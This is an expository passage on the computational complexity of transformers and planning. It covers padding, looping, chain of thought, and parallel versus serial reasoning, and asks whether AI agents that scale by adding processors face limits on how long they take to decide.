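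A transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, partly through attention, which takes weighted averages over the lists of other tokens. Information can therefore cross the whole text in a single layer. Each layer handles all the tokens at the same time, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, a model with 96 layers processes 32,768 tokens in 96 sequential steps.

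The table shows how the power of a transformer depends on the way it runs, assuming that the numbers inside the network have on the order of log n bits.

| How the transformer runs on n tokens | Problems it can solve | Layers in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | Only problems in TC⁰ | Fixed |
| One pass, with polynomially many blank tokens added | Exactly TC⁰ | Fixed |
| Blank tokens, and a block of layers repeated up to a power of log n times | Exactly NC | A power of log n |
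| About log n reasoning tokens before the answer | Only problems in TC⁰ | Proportional to log n |
| Polynomially many reasoning tokens | Exactly P | Polynomial |

The first limit comes from simulating each layer with a few levels of gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that MAJORITY gates are needed to compute the averages in attention. If each number has a fixed number of bits, these gates are unnecessary and one pass stays within AC⁰.

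Under standard conjectures, a transformer with a fixed number of layers also cannot solve some problems in NC in one pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives the example of deciding whether one node in a directed graph can reach another. Deterministic planning includes this problem, so under the same conjectures such a transformer cannot solve every deterministic MDP in one pass. Path doubling solves any deterministic MDP in a number of parallel steps that is a power of log n.

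These limits apply to a fixed network as its inputs grow longer. They do not determine the input length at which a given network begins to fail, and a large network may handle every case that arises in some applications.

### Padding and looping

Adding blank tokens to the input, called padding, lets a transformer do more computation in parallel. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that with polynomial padding, one pass can solve every problem in TC⁰. The proof uses the fact that logical formulas with a majority operator can express all of these problems. If a formula has k variables that each stand for a position in an input of length n, there are nᵏ ways to assign positions to them. Each blank token evaluates the formula for one assignment, and attention combines the results.

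Padding adds width but no depth. The network can gain depth by looping, which means passing the output of a block of layers through the same block again. With padding and on the order of (log n)ᵈ repetitions, a transformer solves exactly the problems in TCᵈ, which are those solvable by circuits like those of TC⁰ but with on the order of (log n)ᵈ levels. Together, these classes make up NC. The network can evaluate a circuit given as input by computing one level of gates per repetition, much as value iteration did on the MDPs built from circuits.

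The 2025 proof assumed an idealised form of attention that averages only over the tokens with the highest score. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) showed that the softmax attention of real models gives the same classes. Wider layers and separate weights for each repetition do not change them either. The classes depend on the number of repetitions and on whether the numbers' precision grows with the input. With fixed precision, looping gives the corresponding classes without MAJORITY gates, and the union of those classes is also NC.

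These equivalences extend the earlier results on planning from an explicit table to transformers. A padded transformer with up to a power of log n repetitions can solve deterministic MDPs, evaluate a fixed policy, and find near-optimal values when the effective horizon is at most a power of log n. It can find exact optimal values for all MDPs only if NC equals P.

The amount of padding may be impractical. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for finding routes in a graph needs on the order of n³ blank tokens for an input of n tokens, or about a billion for an input of 1,000.

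### Steps that do not add depth

Repeating a step many times adds serial power only if the repetitions cannot be combined. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates an internal state by a nonlinear rule, so each update cannot start until the previous one finishes. State-space models, such as Mamba, also update a state at each token, but their updates are linear. A parallel machine can merge several linear updates into one, just as it merged the steps of a fixed policy by squaring a matrix. This makes the models fast to run, but with a fixed number of layers, one pass through the main types of state-space model stays within TC⁰.

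Diffusion models, which produce images and sometimes text by removing noise over many steps, seem more serial than they are. Liu and colleagues prove that if a network in TC⁰ carries out each step, the whole process solves only problems in TC⁰, however many steps it takes, provided that the network is well trained and the dimension of the set of solutions stays fixed as the problem grows. (Here TC⁰ includes circuits that may be hard to find.) The number of steps the model needs depends on that dimension, so a fixed number is enough and any further steps only refine the output.

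### Reasoning written out step by step

A language model can also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before its answer. Each pass produces one token, which is added to the input for the next pass, so each new token can depend on all the earlier ones. In Liu and colleagues' example, the 96-layer model reads 32,768 tokens in 96 sequential steps but needs 3,145,728 to write that many tokens.

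Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. Each token records the machine's latest move and the symbol it wrote. The transformer has no tape, so it reconstructs what the machine would read next:

1. It adds up the machine's past moves to find the current position on the tape.
2. It looks for the last time the machine was at that position.
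3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote there.

With polynomially many tokens, a transformer can therefore solve every problem in P. It cannot solve any others, because an ordinary computer can simulate all its passes in polynomial time. The construction assumes idealised attention and slight changes to the standard design. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that so many passes through a large model are likely to be intractable in practice.

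A second proof is closer to the circuit value problem. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that a transformer of fixed depth can compute any function that has a circuit of T gates by writing about T tokens, one for the value of each gate. They also trained small transformers on the circuit value problem and two other tasks that researchers believe to be serial. Without a chain of thought, the networks needed very many layers or failed. With a chain of thought, they succeeded once they had more than a small number of layers. Training can therefore find such step-by-step solutions, at least with many examples of the intermediate steps.

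Exact planning from an explicit table is in P, so a polynomially long chain of thought is enough for it. But writing one token at a time can make the computation far more serial than the problem requires. Value iteration on the earlier MDP with 1,000 states and 1,000 steps has a depth of 16,000, but a transformer that wrote one operation per token would need about 20 billion sequential passes. A padded transformer that repeated its layers once or a few times for each round of value iteration could do the operations within a round in parallel, so it would need only thousands of repetitions.

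When the Markov decision process is described compactly, exact planning over polynomially many steps is PSPACE-complete, so even a polynomially long chain of thought cannot solve every instance unless P equals PSPACE.

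## Does the theorem limit agents that grow by adding processors?

A developer with a larger budget can buy a thousand times as many processors, but not processors that each run a thousand times faster. If planning is hard to parallelise, an AI agent that grows mainly by adding processors may at some point stop deciding any faster. The argument has five premises:

1. NC is smaller than P.
2. The agent's decisions include general planning problems, with both chance and choice.
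3. The agent needs exact answers, or near-optimal answers over long effective horizons.
4. The problems it meets are among the hard ones.
5. Adding processors does not make any single processor faster.

The conclusion is that beyond some point, added hardware does not shorten the time the agent needs to reach a good decision.

Adding processors eventually brings little further speedup on any task, even adding up a list. By Brent's bound, this happens once their number exceeds the work divided by the depth. The premises matter because they determine how the minimum time grows with problem size. If planning were in NC, much larger problems would take hardly any longer to solve given enough processors, but under the first premise this is not true of exact planning in the worst case. The theorem does not give this minimum time in seconds, so whether the limit matters also depends on how fast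 the processors are and how soon the agent must decide.

### One fast processor against a million slow ones

Suppose agent A has one processor that performs 10⁹ steps a second, and agent B has a million processors that each perform 10⁶. In total, B performs a thousand times as many steps a second as A, but each of its steps takes a thousand times as long. The table compares them on the two planning problems from the discussion of Brent's bound and on a chain of a billion steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

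| Task | Work | Depth | Time for A | Time for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with a million states and 1,000 steps | 10¹¹ | 9,000 | 100 s | 0.11 s |
| Planning with 1,000 states and a million steps | 10¹¹ | 9 million | 100 s | 9.1 s |
| One chain of dependent steps | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | 1 s | 1,000 s |

B is faster than A whenever the work is more than about 1,000 times the depth. Value iteration meets this condition on both planning problems, so B plans faster even when the horizon is a million steps.

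If B gets ten times as many processors, its time falls from 0.11 to 0.019 seconds on the first problem and from 9.1 to 9.0 seconds on the second, and stays at 1,000 seconds on the chain. On the second problem, B has reached the limit of value iteration. Nine seconds is short enough for an agent that decides once an hour but far too long for one driving a car.

These times measure latency, the wait for the answer to one problem. Throughput is the number of problems an agent solves in a given time, and B's is much higher. If a million customers each bring a separate chain of a billion steps, B assigns one chain to each processor and finishes them all in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A needs a million seconds, or about 12 days, although its first customer has an answer after one second. With 1,000 customers, the two agents finish at the same time.

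The five-premise argument concerns only latency. More processors let an agent serve more customers even if no single answer arrives sooner. Latency matters most when decisions depend on earlier ones. If each of ten chains starts from the previous chain's answer, A finishes in ten seconds and B in almost three hours.

### Whether the agent plans under chance

The first premise is unproven but widely believed, so the argument depends mainly on whether agents face the kind of problem the theorem describes.

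Planning from an explicit table is in NC if transitions are deterministic or the agent has no choice of actions, and an agent can sometimes make its transitions deterministic. Gwern Branwen gives an example in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against the view that computational complexity will keep AI systems weak. A warehouse robot may be worse at navigating than a human worker, but its owner can put white lines or barcodes on the floor so that it can always determine its location. If the robot's moves are also fully predictable, finding the quickest route is a shortest-path problem, which path doubling solves in a few rounds.

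Planning in a world without chance can still be hard to parallelise if the agent describes that world by variables instead of a table. Liu and colleagues give the example of Newtonian mechanics. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that billiard balls bouncing off walls and each other can carry out any computation. Predicting the balls' positions is therefore as hard to parallelise, in general, as running an arbitrary program.

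An agent can avoid many such predictions by taking one step, watching the result and then choosing the next. The world then does the serial part of the calculation, as in Feng and Zhong's circuit-filling process. This doesn't work for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as where to build a factory, because the agent has to foresee the consequences before it acts.

### How exact and how far ahead

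Few agents need exact answers. Branwen cites a travelling-salesman problem in which the goal is to find the shortest tour through 1,904,711 cities. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard in general, but by 2007 researchers had found a tour within 0.0474% of the optimum for this problem. That example concerns total work rather than parallel time. In parallel planning, tolerating errors is sure to help only when the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead the agent has to look, is short.

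An agent can often reduce the number of rounds by planning in larger units. Suppose agent B acts ten times a second and plans for the coming year, which is about 315 million steps. At a depth of nine per round, value iteration would take about 47 minutes even with unlimited processors. If B plans in days instead, the 365 rounds take about three milliseconds, and B can work out the details of each day as it arrives. Liu and colleagues suggest reformulating serial problems in coarser terms, and also mention value estimates that stop after a fixed number of steps. A plan in days will miss opportunities that depend on exact timing, and no theorem guarantees that the loss is small.

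Small losses can also matter a great deal in a contest. Branwen argues that slightly better AI systems could have large effects, since a slight advantage on each move of a chess game leads to almost certain victory, and an investor who beats the market by 1% a year can make a fortune. The same reasoning counts against approximation, because an agent whose plans are slightly worse than a rival's may lose nearly every time.

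### One long chain of reasoning or many short ones

Experiments with language models give some evidence of how much serial computation particular tasks need. A developer can use the same number of tokens for one long chain of thought or for several shorter chains that run at the same time. A majority vote then decides among the shorter chains' answers, or a checker picks out a correct one.

In *Let Me Think!* (2025), Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues designed a task that strongly favours the long chain. The model receives a shuffled list of links between numbered points, which form two separate networks of the same shape, and must say which of two target points is in the same network as a given starting point. Each network is a row of junctions. A short path of three links and a long path of five connect each junction to the next, and a dead end also branches off.

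Small four-layer transformers were trained on three kinds of worked example. The first showed only the shortest path to the target, the second showed a path that might include detours, and the third showed a complete search, including dead ends. On networks with five levels of junctions, the model trained on complete searches found a valid route every time. The model trained on paths with detours found one 11% of the time, and the model trained on shortest paths never did.

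The shortest-path model could not compute far enough ahead to identify the right branch. Its success rate was the same as choosing at random at every junction, 1/48 with three levels and 1/768 with five. Running the model many times and keeping any chain that reaches a target helps, but a 99% chance of success requires about 220 chains with three levels and about 3,500 with five, so the number of processors needed grows exponentially with the number of levels.

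Three open models with 32 billion parameters behaved similarly on a smaller network. They needed roughly a thousand tokens per chain to do better than guessing, and majority voting helped only beyond that length. Mirtaheri and colleagues also proved a general version of the result, assuming that some problems solvable with logarithmic memory lie outside TC⁰. One chain of polynomial length can solve the task, but a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length barely beats random guessing.

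However, the task is not P-complete. Checking whether two points are connected takes only logarithmic memory, so the problem is in NC, and parallel hardware can solve it in a few rounds of path doubling. The short chains fail because they run separately and never combine their partial results.

Ordinary mathematics problems give mixed results. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason for as many tokens as the prompt requests. On four sets of mathematics problems, one longer chain almost always beat a majority vote over shorter chains with the same total number of tokens. Voting still helped, in some cases by more than 10%. Accuracy rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the chain's length, so serial computation had diminishing returns too.

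Liu and colleagues cite a similar finding by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues on graduate-level science questions. Longer chains kept improving the answers until they filled the model's context window, whereas the gains from voting levelled off.

In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Whenever a model tried to finish its reasoning, they inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue. On grade-school math problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average chain of reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens.

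When the same model spent 16,000 tokens on separate chains and took a majority vote, its accuracy rose about ten points above its normal level. Across the three models and three sets of problems, voting beat the forced long chains by up to 22%. According to Ghosal and colleagues, accuracy declined because the model's final answers to the same question varied more as the chains grew longer. This variation at first helped the model reach the right answer but later made it miss.

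Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each team lengthened the chains. Aggarwal and Welleck trained their model to make good use of extra tokens and compared chains of at most a few thousand tokens. Ghosal and colleagues forced models to continue after they had finished. A normal chain on the grade-school problems took 385 tokens, so 16,000 tokens were enough for about 40 complete attempts. In the network task, each short chain ended before it could solve the problem. Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that once chains are long enough, adding more chains becomes the better use of tokens.

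Parallel attempts help most when the agent can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, 459 independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. If one succeeds, a checker will find it, but a majority vote will probably choose a common wrong answer.

### Long tasks and deep networks

Long tasks also make errors more likely. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. With p = 0.99, this chance falls to one half after about 69 steps, and with p = 0.999, after about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to show how small improvements in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

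They tested it on a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, then a list of words whose numbers it must add. Models from 2025 that had to answer immediately could not reliably add more than six numbers. With a chain of thought, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude-4 Sonnet 432, with at least 80% of their answers correct.

Sinha and colleagues then checked whether parallel computation could replace the chain of thought. They had a 12-billion-parameter model answer directly many times and took a majority vote, using as many tokens in total as its chain of thought would use. Voting improved the results only slightly.

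P-completeness can't be the reason, because adding a list of numbers is one of the easiest tasks to parallelise. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and also tried multiplying a sequence of 2 × 2 matrices, with similar results for chains of thought, but that task is in NC too. Voting across attempts removes only the errors that differ between them, and attempts by the same model probably share many.

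The earlier comparison of deep and wide networks on a simulated humanoid calls for similar caution. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the wide network has about a hundred times as many connections between its hidden layers as the deep one. It still performed worse, so the extra hardware it needed would have been wasted. But the deep network has only four more layers to run in sequence, which add almost nothing to the time per decision. The experiment shows that a little more depth can help much more than extra width, but not that good control of a humanoid needs the thousands of sequential steps that would make latency a serious problem.

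None of these tasks is a hard planning problem in the theorem's sense, so they support the premise about hard cases only indirectly, by showing that present models often use serial computation better than independent parallel attempts. On the mathematics problems that Ghosal and colleagues used, forcing models to produce long chains did not work better than independent parallel attempts.

### Teams of agents

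Developers can also use extra hardware to run several agents that exchange messages. Unlike separate chains, these agents can combine partial results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, all with the same tools, prompts and total computing budget.

The results depended strongly on the task. In financial analysis, where the work divides into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. In web browsing, agents that communicated directly with each other did 9.2% better. But on a game that requires planning a sequence of dependent steps, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

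Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where that agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Errors spread more easily when nobody checked the agents' work. By the study's measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. The study's statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it identifies the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases.

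It is hard to tell whether the losses on the planning game support the five-premise argument, because the experiment fixed the total computing budget. Larger teams had fewer tokens for each agent, and Kim and colleagues attribute the losses partly to this. An agent that grows by adding processors, by contrast, has a larger budget each time. The experiment also measured the quality of the results, whereas the argument is about the time needed to reach them.

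*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that as teams of agents grew, each agent at first used tokens more efficiently. In still larger teams, coordination overhead rose and returns diminished. More structured coordination gave a better balance of quality, cost and delay than existing frameworks.

The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, in which he argues that adding people to a late project makes it later. One of his reasons is that the number of pairs who may need to talk grows faster than the team. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. This communication overhead is separate from P-completeness, because it also affects tasks that are easy to parallelise in theory. In practice, it may stop a team from growing long before the depth of the problem does.

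### Faster processors and better programs

Adding processors of the same kind doesn't make any single processor faster, so the last premise holds by definition for the agents in the argument. But real developers can spend part of their money on speed. Liu and colleagues recommend investing in processors with high clock rates and less data movement, and give the example of Cerebras, which builds chips the size of a whole silicon wafer for very fast access to memory.

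Software can also shorten the serial part. Branwen observes that careful programming, good cache use and specialised hardware can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude without changing its complexity class. If agent B found a program that needed a tenth as many dependent steps, its time on the long chain would fall from 1,000 seconds to 100, which adding processors could not do.

B is well suited to searching for such programs because it can test a million candidates at once. An agent with many slow processors can therefore use its throughput to reduce its latency. Each improvement still requires a better program or a better chip, and for exact planning the theorem limits how much a better program can help.

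### The objection from heuristics

Branwen wrote his essay mainly in reply to the technologist Ramez Naam, who argued that the difficulty of designing an intelligent system grows faster than the intelligence of the result. By Naam's figures, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen answers that the AI could copy itself, producing an equally intelligent successor at very little cost.

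An agent that grows by adding processors is copying itself, which raises its throughput. Branwen argues that huge numbers of human-level copies would change the world even if none were better than a human at any particular task. He is right that the five-premise argument gives no reason to doubt this. But a million copies may take as long as one copy to solve a single serial problem.

More broadly, he objects that complexity theorems usually describe exact, general methods in the worst case, while agents can use heuristics. Programs that solve logical formulas routinely handle planning problems with millions of variables, although the general problem is NP-complete. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online forum post, makes the same objection to using complexity theory to set practical limits on AI. The objection also applies to Markov decision process planning, since policy iteration often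 needs fewer than 20 rounds in practice.

A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI* replied that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. For MDPs, there is evidence about the difficulty of approximation but much less about average difficulty. The known hard cases encode circuits or proof systems, and no theorem establishes how often similar structures occur in the problems that agents face.

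Opponents can make hard cases more common. Branwen mentions that an attacker can trigger the slow worst case of the sorting algorithm Quicksort by choosing its input. Similarly, a rival that knows which heuristic an agent relies on can try to create situations in which the heuristic fails. If the agent then falls back on a slower exact method, it is subject to the serial limit when a delay may do the most harm.

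### The objection from stored computation

An agent can do much of its serial computation before it has to decide. For example, the owner of a trained network can copy it to new processors without repeating the training. Branwen points out that producing a world-class human player of the board game Go takes 15 years or more of practice and a very large pool of children to choose from, whereas the Go program AlphaZero can be copied from one computer to another.

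B is better than A at preparing answers in advance, because that depends on throughput. Suppose a decision requires a chain of a billion steps that starts from the current situation. If 20 yes-or-no variables describe the situation, there are about a million possibilities. B can work out the answers to all of them in about 33 minutes, while A would need 12 days. B can then look up any answer immediately instead of spending 1,000 seconds computing it.

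With 40 variables there are about a trillion situations, and B would need about 35 years to prepare for them all. So it would have to prepare only for the likeliest ones, or train a network to find a rule that covers many of them.

Liu and colleagues cite data from Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson on programs that play the board game Hex by combining a trained network with a search through possible moves. However much training a program had received, it played better when it searched more positions before each move, and only programs that searched could play perfectly. The computation stored through training did not fully replace fresh computation during play, even in a game with fixed and simple rules. But parts of such a search can run in parallel, so the result does not show how much of the fresh computation had to be serial.

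### The objection from rivals

Branwen's last relevant objection is that the same theorems apply to every rival, so they do not protect anyone from a stronger competitor. Go is as hard in the worst case for a program as for a person, yet programs beat the best human players. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that to defeat humanity, machines would only need better imperfect heuristics than people have, not a fast way to solve all NP-complete problems.

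The same reasoning applies to parallel time when the competitors have equally fast processors. Neither can then reduce the number of steps a problem requires in sequence by adding processors, and the advantage goes to the one with the better program, the better approximation or more precomputed answers.

The theorem affects rival agents unequally when their processor speeds differ. If the outcome depends on a single long chain of dependent steps that neither agent has prepared for, A finishes 999 seconds before B, and B cannot close the gap by doubling its processors. B has the advantage when the outcome depends on how many separate problems each agent can solve in a day. It solves a thousand times as many as A, and doubling its processors would double that ratio.
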